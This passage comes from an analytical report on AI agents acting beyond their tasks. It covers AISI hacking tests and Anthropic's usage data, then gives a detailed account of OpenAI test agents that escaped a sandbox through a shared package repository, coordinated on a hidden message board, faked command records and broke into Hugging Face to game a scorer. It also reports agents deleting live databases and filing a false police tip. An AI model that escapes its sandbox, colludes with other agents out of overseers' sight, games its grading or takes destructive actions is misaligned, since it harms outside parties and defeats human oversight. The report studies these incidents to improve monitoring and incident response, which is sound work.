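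AISI kept the internet off this time, but faulty settings affected these runs, as they had the July runs. If this can happen at an institute that specialises in such work, an ordinary business should not assume that its own sandbox is set up as intended.

### Safeguards off

AISI disabled the classifiers in July, September and December. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warns that the December results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment. Souly and colleagues also think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour they observed. Their 29.2% figure is the rate of attempts by a model without safeguards, and a customer's agent would presumably complete fewer attacks.

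It is hard to work out how many forbidden actions the classifiers would prevent, because a blocked agent can try again. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of forbidden actions and the agent tries another route after each block. If the classifier judges each attempt independently, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is about 40%. An operator can avoid this problem by stopping the agent at the first block, though this interrupts some work. To measure the effect properly, testers would have to run the same scenarios with and without the classifiers.

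These classifiers look for hacking. They are unlikely to flag the seed shop's agent when it changes the dates of seven orders, because that is an ordinary database command. Turning them off therefore greatly distorts a hacking test but would hardly affect a bookkeeping test.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when something suggests that its surroundings are simulated, which Souly and colleagues regard as the main limitation of their results. Astra's reasoning often addressed whether the network and the people were real, and sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that they were not. If Astra would not have attacked real people, the 29.2% rate is too high. But a model might also behave better than usual when there are signs of a test, in which case the rate is too low. AISI could not tell how much of the difference between Astra and its predecessors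 came from reasoning that the setting might be simulated.

There is some evidence that believing a target to be fake is a poor excuse for attacking it. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It also wrongly identified signs of fakery, and once dismissed a file's 64-character fingerprint as synthetic because it had counted 63 characters. In the July test the people were real, and AISI could not establish how far Mythos 5 recognised this. A model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is safe only if it can reliably tell real targets from fake ones, and neither test suggests that these models can.

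### From test rates to ordinary use

Small differences in the test conditions, such as a new attack or one added sentence, changed the rates greatly. Each rate therefore applies only to the combination of task, wording, model and safeguards tested.

The tests show that agents can exceed their task without an attacker, and that conditions such as repeated failure, vague limits and an open internet connection make this more likely. Operators can use these findings to decide what to block and what to watch for, but to predict the number of incidents a year they would also need to know how often agents at work meet such conditions. A security company's agent might face an impossible hacking challenge with the internet open every week, while a seed shop's agent may never face one.

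## What is known about agents in everyday use

The companies that sell agents hold most of the records that could show how often agents at work meet such conditions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed account a developer has drawn from them. It uses two sources. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 calls to software tools made through the company's API, which customers use to build their own agents on its models. Anthropic can see these calls only one at a time because it can't reliably tell which belong to the same run. Privacy rules also kept its staff from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

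### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic measured the length of "turns" in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

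AISI's December hacking simulation, by comparison, had a median run of 15.4 hours with the newest model. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a turn is only part of a task, but most coding agents evidently get input from a person long before they have failed for hours. Still, a company whose programmers start 10,000 turns a month could expect about ten that last over 45 minutes.

These figures cover only interactive sessions, in which somebody has typed a request. They leave out agents that start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes, which are the most likely to run unwatched. The figures are also nearly a year old. A later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, but that average does not measure how closely they watched it.

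### Approving, interrupting and asking

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user turns this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. This is plausible, since users who must approve every command can refuse one and have little need to interrupt. But an interruption shows only that the user was watching at that moment. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Few seem to have been stopping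 an agent that had exceeded its authority. Anthropic also concludes that regulators should not require approval for every action. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, but NIST also warns against too many approval requests.

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of real coding sessions, agents stopped to ask much less often than Anthropic found, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. The sample may explain part of the difference. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that developers had to install a logging tool to take part in SWE-chat, which limited it to a few hundred projects and favoured successful work. Until this is resolved, operators shouldn't count on an agent to ask when it is unsure.

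Frequent correction doesn't guarantee good supervision either. In *SWE-chat*, users objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts, whether they shared the programming with it or left it all to the agent. But a security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote all the code, compared with 0.15 when users and the agent shared the work and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, and scanners raise false alarms.

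Many of these corrections arise because people work out what they want as they go. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with two other products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers in those sessions rarely specified the task at the start. This makes NIST's definition of a control incident harder to apply, because it is hard to say that an agent broke a limit its user hadn't thought of yet.

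### What agents do, and what nobody can undo

Most of this evidence, and most of the use, comes from programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Software development accounted for 67% of these tools and 90% of downloads.

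Stein also found that tools that take actions, rather than only fetch or analyse information, rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Most of these tools do things of moderate consequence, such as editing files, but some make payments. The count covers public collections, so it misses tools that organisations such as banks build for their own agents.

Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the calls in its sample were irreversible. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

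Because an agent may make many calls in one task, the share of tasks that include an irreversible call could be much higher than 0.8%. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Such calls probably cluster in certain jobs, so many tasks would have none and some would have several. Most of them need not be harmful. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which is often what the operator wanted. Claude also had to judge each call from its immediate context, and it could not tell whether a trade or a payment was real or part of a test.

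### What developers disclose

An operator who buys an agent depends on the seller to explain how it behaves and how to stop it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, but did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

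The researchers found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Only four agents had a system card, a developer's report on tests and risks, that covered the agent as well as the model inside it. A report on the model alone leaves out the scaffolding, permissions and software tools, where much of the risk arises. A developer with an empty entry may have run tests and kept the results private, but operators can't use those results in their planning.

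Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) ran autonomously and had none. On some business platforms, a company could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If one agent malfunctions, the company has to choose between leaving it running and stopping all the others, including those that answer customers, unless it can revoke the faulty agent's credential separately. Twelve of the 30 agents gave users no way to monitor use, or only notified them when they reached a usage limit.

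Some of these products have probably gained a stop button since the Index was compiled. The researchers also chose general-purpose agents that were popular or came from large companies, so the results may not hold for smaller or more specialised products.

### Watching systems after release

NIST examined the problem from the side of the people who do the monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report also known as NIST AI 800-4, drew on three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 participants, from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the statements from both sources by theme. They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

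- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operations:** does it provide consistent service across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** how do people interact with it, and is it transparent to them?
- **Security:** is it vulnerable to attack or misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** what are its wider effects on people?

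Rao and colleagues treat incident monitoring as a method that serves all six, and found it poorly developed. Participants did not know what to do after monitoring revealed an anomaly, who was responsible for fixing it, or where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The public incident databases each use their own criteria, and participants complained that what gets monitored depends heavily on news coverage. They also said that logs are scattered across many systems and that companies collect usage data but seldom study it.

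This is evidence of what practitioners found difficult in the spring of 2025, before most of the guidance and incidents of 2026. People who attend a workshop on monitoring may also be more likely than others to think monitoring is neglected. Their complaint that companies have little incentive to report incidents will be harder to remedy than the rest, because guidance on where to send reports doesn't give companies a reason to send them.

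### Surveys by people with something to sell

Many writers rely on surveys because good reporting is lacking. The best-known figure is that 65% of enterprises had an incident related to an AI agent within a year. It comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, which surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells products for controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), an article on Token Security's website, describes the incident as "a security incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which could include a script with no model in it.

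Two similar surveys make the 65% figure harder to interpret. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) had a different sponsor and appeared five days before the 65% announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates.

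| Sponsor | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418 | A security incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow in the past year | 65% |
| Zenity | 445 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Cequence Security | 202 | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |

The first two surveys covered nearly the same thing, a few months apart, but their results differ by 18 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven points, so the rest must come from the wording, the timing or the choice of respondents. The two figures of 65% match only by coincidence, because they measure different things, and an agent can exceed its scope without causing a security incident.

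Sponsors also tend to describe the results in the most alarming way. In the Zenity survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their permissions, 8% said agents never did, and the other 39% said neither. Zenity's chief executive nevertheless called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations".

Respondents probably report their organisation's controls more reliably than they report incidents, although the sponsors sell remedies for weak controls too. In the Token Security survey, only 11% said that their organisation automatically blocks an agent that exceeds its scope. In the Cequence survey, 54.5% needed hours of manual work to detect and contain such an action, and just over 46% could not easily produce a full record of what an agent had done in the past 30 days. Organisations without such a record will miss some incidents and may wrongly blame agents for others, so even honest answers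 could understate or overstate the number of incidents.

### The missing denominator

Even an accurate survey would not show how risky agents are, because the share of organisations with an incident also depends on how much they use agents. If one run in 10,000 causes an incident, a company with 100 runs a year has a 1% chance of at least one incident that year, while a company with 10,000 runs has a 63% chance. A survey in which 63% of companies reported an incident in the past year could therefore mean that one run in 10,000 went wrong, if each company had 10,000 runs, or about one in 100, if each had 100.

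Researchers calculate an incident rate by dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs or actions. AISI could do this for its July tests because it knew there were 122 runs, but nobody has published such a count for agents in general use. Anthropic's million calls are a sample from one company, so they show proportions rather than totals, and some of the riskiest calls appear to be security tests.

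Incident rates also depend on the unit used. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 coding sessions with more than 355,000 calls to software tools, or about 59 calls per session. If six of those sessions had included an incident, the rate would be one in 1,000 sessions or about one in 59,000 calls. The rate per call would also fall if agents read more files, even if they deleted just as many. The most useful rate would therefore count only actions that can change external state.

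Researchers can now count agents' actions on at least one platform, GitHub, where programmers share code. *AgentLogs* provides full logs from agents that run there, including every call and its result. But each session runs in a fresh sandbox and the agent submits its work as a proposed change, so researchers can learn little from the logs about agents that make payments or edit live databases. People who don't operate those agents can't easily count them either. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents in the Index identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

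An operator can at least count its own runs. If the seed shop's agent has completed 300 runs without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 1% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. At ten runs a day, that record is compatible with an incident every ten days on average or with none for years.

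## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Without reliable incident rates, operators have to learn about serious failures mainly from individual cases. The best documented so far is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face published a technical timeline that month. OpenAI released a 37-page account on 26 August, the same day as a 91-page study by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

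### The test and its shared repository

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that stop customers from hacking with its models.

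The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, an internally hosted package repository. Many agents shared one login for it. Artifactory could retrieve files from outside, and agents could see traces of what others had done there. Agents could therefore use it to pass messages between sandboxes and, if they found a flaw in it, to reach the internet.

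### From a note to a break-in

OpenAI's narrative begins on 8 May, although its table of events lists a file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left the first message, a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own.

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
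|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another notes in Artifactory | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | An alert led OpenAI's responders to the message board, but the test continued |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the compromise and rebuilt the service |
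| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and, a day later, the public |

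The agents got into Hugging Face by combining logins that users had left exposed online with flaws in the company's own systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in a single server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They obtained passwords and keys, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also affected two customers of other companies who had nothing to do with the test. They took over a computing environment that one customer rented from the cloud company Modal, and used the other customer's account on a different platform to store files.

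OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11 July, whereas Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions starting on 9 July, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The dates differ mostly because the companies count different things. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a daily breakdown in which the first two days cover the agents' escape and reconnaissance. Hugging Face says the agents spent about two and a half days inside its own systems, which fits OpenAI's dates.

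### What the agents wanted

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new message board up to 13 July. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

Those 1,200 agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of the 1,200 had been given an impossible task and had looked for a way to cheat. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

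OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had discovered how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face in the hope of getting past this check. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and passed.

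The evidence on motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most were interested in both. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications closely. Both motives are cases of specification gaming, but they call for different precautions, because keeping the answers off the internet would not deter an agent that wants to learn how it will be marked.

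Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that its "task [was] impossible, peers doing it" and carried on. Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did, so an operator cannot count on one agent to report another.

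### Three early signals

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it or why nobody stopped the agents.

On 27 June, a security tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice either, but a plausible one is that hacking is expected in a hacking test. Tracing the activity to the company's own test should have raised the question of whether the test was still under control, even though such a finding is usually reassuring.

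The third signal was the outage. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and treated it as a serious compromise. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. The next day, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge of incident response either did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. The repair therefore addressed the software flaw but left the impossible tasks and the persistent model in place. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

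Missing the signal in May delayed the response, and may also have left the research model more inclined to build the second message board. OpenAI was training the model while the first board was in use, and later found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication.

OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It has not published how many similar alerts its staff correctly dismissed, so outsiders cannot tell how hard this one was to recognise. But the responders on 27 June had already identified the most important facts, so better detection would not have helped them much. They needed a rule, or an instruction from someone with authority, that agents using a forbidden channel was a reason to stop.

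### How OpenAI found out whose agents they were

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion, but did not name its operator. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

A separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure alerted the company. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, and took control of a machine running Artifactory. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model, tested the same day, created a new administrator credential from key material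 left by earlier agents. Stopping the agents that caused an incident is therefore not enough if later agents can use what they left behind.

OpenAI's responders still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on the outside platform, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its investigation. If it had that address on 17 July, when OpenAI first contacted it, the companies missed a chance to make the connection three days earlier.

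Much of the response relied on existing measures. OpenAI had security monitoring, on-call responders, a written AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a practice of reporting flaws to software makers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it within three days of cutting off the agents, before it knew who was behind them.

OpenAI had no reliable way to halt every test of a given type at once, and was still developing one in August. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but later found another version running and stopped it on 29 July. The two companies matched their evidence through an informal exchange about stolen credentials, because neither had a procedure for asking the other whether its agents were responsible.

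Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack with AI models hosted by other companies, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. Noqta's *Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026) reports that they switched to GLM 5.2, a model they could run on their own hardware. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Companies can avoid this delay by arranging such access before an attack or keeping a suitable model ready.

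### Who investigated, and what evidence survived

OpenAI investigated the incident itself with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and invited METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour. The parties agreed on the terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

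The outside reviewers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate or how OpenAI had handled the incident. The account of who saw which signal therefore comes only from OpenAI, and no outsider has checked it.

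The repeated visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On the second, they searched that set for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found the writers of only three. OpenAI then supplied a much larger collection, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. These agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity. If the investigators had stopped after their second visit, they would have based their conclusions on a minority of what the agents did.

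Some gaps remain:

- The rebuild on 6 July wiped the earlier message board from the running service. OpenAI preserved the old storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.
- OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to alter it. The investigators think that tampering was unlikely but cannot rule it out.
- About 7% of the transcripts contain faked records of commands, because agents were practising ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious.
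- Many agents stopped at once early on 12 July, including the main coordinators of the attack. Nobody has explained why, so the attack may have weakened partly by accident.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read transcripts that were often millions of words long. They noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. They could not have covered so much material in six days without AI, but they did not test their findings against a different company's model.

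In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but say they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions. An investigator who depends on a company's goodwill for access will always face this pressure. On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had called for independent investigations that also trace the causes of misbehaviour in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months.

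### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assignments. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was over 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

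ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve through the specified flaw. If that is right, models must have captured some of those tasks' flags in other ways, which OpenAI's scoring would not have detected. The test may therefore have overstated the models' skill as well as encouraging them to cheat.

Training had also taught the research model that such shortcuts could earn rewards. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. The seed shop's agent similarly changed order dates to satisfy a test. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

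After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and scaffolding from its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. In AISI's simulations, one sentence about scope also greatly reduced Astra's attacks. OpenAI had to switch off its hacking filters to measure hacking ability, but it could probably have set firmer limits without spoiling the measurement.

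### The plan to centralise incident response

OpenAI's report sets out changes to security, monitoring and training, along with a new procedure for misbehaving agents. The procedure will be part of the existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around limits and unauthorised communication between agents, and how urgently they must do so. It will name the teams that must take part and the people who may pause a run, isolate systems, arrange for affected parties to be told and approve a restart.

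An expanded system will support this procedure by monitoring models' written reasoning and actions during training and tests. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most serious alerts will page someone at any hour. If the on-call teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

These rules would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, and the message board alone would have been enough to require escalation. A named person would then have had to decide whether the test could continue, rather than on-call staff with no specific guidance on agents.

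OpenAI also says its new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company was testing the monitor on an incident it already understood, and did not say how many false alarms the same settings would produce. Under the 30-minute rule, every doubtful alert would interrupt research, so frequent false alarms would be disruptive.

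Much of the plan was unfinished in August. OpenAI was still writing the severity levels and building the software that would end a test if nobody answered a page. The plan's value will depend on whether staff follow it when stopping a test would delay an important model. OpenAI already had a response plan and people on call before the incident, but these arrangements did not tell staff what to do about agents that cooperated without permission.

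### An ordinary break-in or a new kind of incident

Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring, describes the agents' path through Hugging Face as familiar. The agents used hostile content to run code on one machine, collected credentials there and moved on to others. Elastic has an interest in saying that its existing products can detect this, but much of OpenAI's account supports its description. The agents exploited exposed logins and a credential shared by many sandboxes. They also discovered previously unknown flaws, as skilled human intruders sometimes do. OpenAI still recommends least privilege, separation between systems and strong authentication.

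In *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong commentator writes that OpenAI's staff "think the problem is mostly prosaic. It's not." Cotra, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and fears it may be the last.

Their case rests more on how the agents behaved than on the techniques they used. No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They recruited one another, divided up the work and agreed on signals for holding or vetoing an action. Some risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer, even though this would not help with their own tasks. A person planning such an attack would have had to find and persuade hundreds of accomplices, whereas these agents joined within hours.

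Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Many of the joint projects failed, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. But even inefficient cooperation was dangerous, because one agent's discovery was soon available to all the others.

For Hugging Face, this was largely an ordinary intrusion carried out unusually fast, and its defenders needed the usual skills plus an AI model that would not refuse their requests. In the terms NIST later used, Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident, while OpenAI had a control incident. OpenAI handled the events of early July as an ordinary compromise and fixed one flaw, but the agents found another within days. A determined human intruder might have done the same, but OpenAI could have shut these agents down, and it instead started more of them on 7 July.

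## Other incidents and how long they took to surface

Hugging Face noticed its intruders itself and cut them off after about two and a half days. Few of the other outside parties that agents reached in 2026 noticed anything. Most learned of it from the agent's developer, in several cases months later.

The table lists the main cases in the order the agents acted. In the two marked "in use", a customer was using the agent. The others happened while a developer, or an organisation working with one, was training or testing the agent. Dashes mark dates and names missing from the accounts discussed below.

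| Case | Agent acted | Detected | By whom | Affected party told | Made public | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit (in use) | July 2025 | Within days | The customer | Already knew | July 2025 | Live database deleted |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | August | Anthropic | By 9 September | 9 September | Outside systems entered |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | From 27 July | 30 July | Data taken, records deleted, malicious code run on 15 systems |
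| PocketOS (in use) | May | – | PocketOS | Already knew | – | Live database and backups deleted |
| Google | May | By late July | Irregular told Google | – | By 19 September | Three companies' systems entered, reportedly no information taken |
| Meta | – | By late July | Irregular told Meta | – | By September | One company's systems entered |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | – | – | 10 September | By October | Unauthorised access |
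| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic | 7 October | 9 October | False tip, stopped by a spam filter |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | AISI | – | 4 August | None found |

The two deployment failures were easy to notice because the operators lost their own data. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. He published the story himself. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, came across mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the production database and its backups. It is harder to notice when an agent copies somebody else's database, because the owner finds nothing missing.

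### Where the time went

In the Philadelphia case, the warning came late mostly because Anthropic was slow to notice the incident, rather than slow to report it. Its Claude Haiku 4.5 model was inventing tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages when it reached a police site for unsolved murders. It filled in a form claiming to recall "someone matching the description" in the area. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the false tip 72 days later and took another nine days to tell the department, which called the delay "unacceptable".

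Most of the delay in disclosing the three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July also came before anyone noticed them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, but the company did not look for such cases until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its old transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified all three incidents the next. A fourth case, from January, emerged only in August because the original search had missed some transcripts.

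AISI was quicker, taking three days to notice its agents' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* records that AISI reported it publicly on 4 August.

Google, by contrast, was slow to tell the public. Irregular, the security company that ran the tests, says it informed the developers in late July, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*. Google confirmed the breaches in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google had seen no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google also says it told the three affected companies, so the people who needed to change passwords may have known well before the public.

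The warning about the Medicare portal, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia, came 84 days after the access. Better monitoring would help OpenAI notice such access sooner, and a rule about whom to call would reduce the delay before it warns the affected organization.

Delay can also destroy evidence. The security executive writing in TechRadar says that companies typically keep logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia would have had six days left to save its records of 18 June. An organisation whose systems an agent entered in January would have had no logs of it left by August, so it could not have used them to check the developer's account.

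Ordinary defences limited some of the harm even though nobody had recognised that an agent was involved. The police spam filter caught the false tip, and PyPI, the public registry for Python software, automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after one of Anthropic's agents published it. Neither defence led anyone to warn the developer. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the break-ins.

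### One supplier, four developers

All four of Anthropic's break-ins occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, which its July account names as Irregular. Irregular says the breaches disclosed by OpenAI, Meta and Google were part of the same issue. (The Hugging Face intrusion was separate, since OpenAI was running that test in its own research network.)

In each of Anthropic's tests, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Unlike OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case, the agents did not need to defeat a sandbox.

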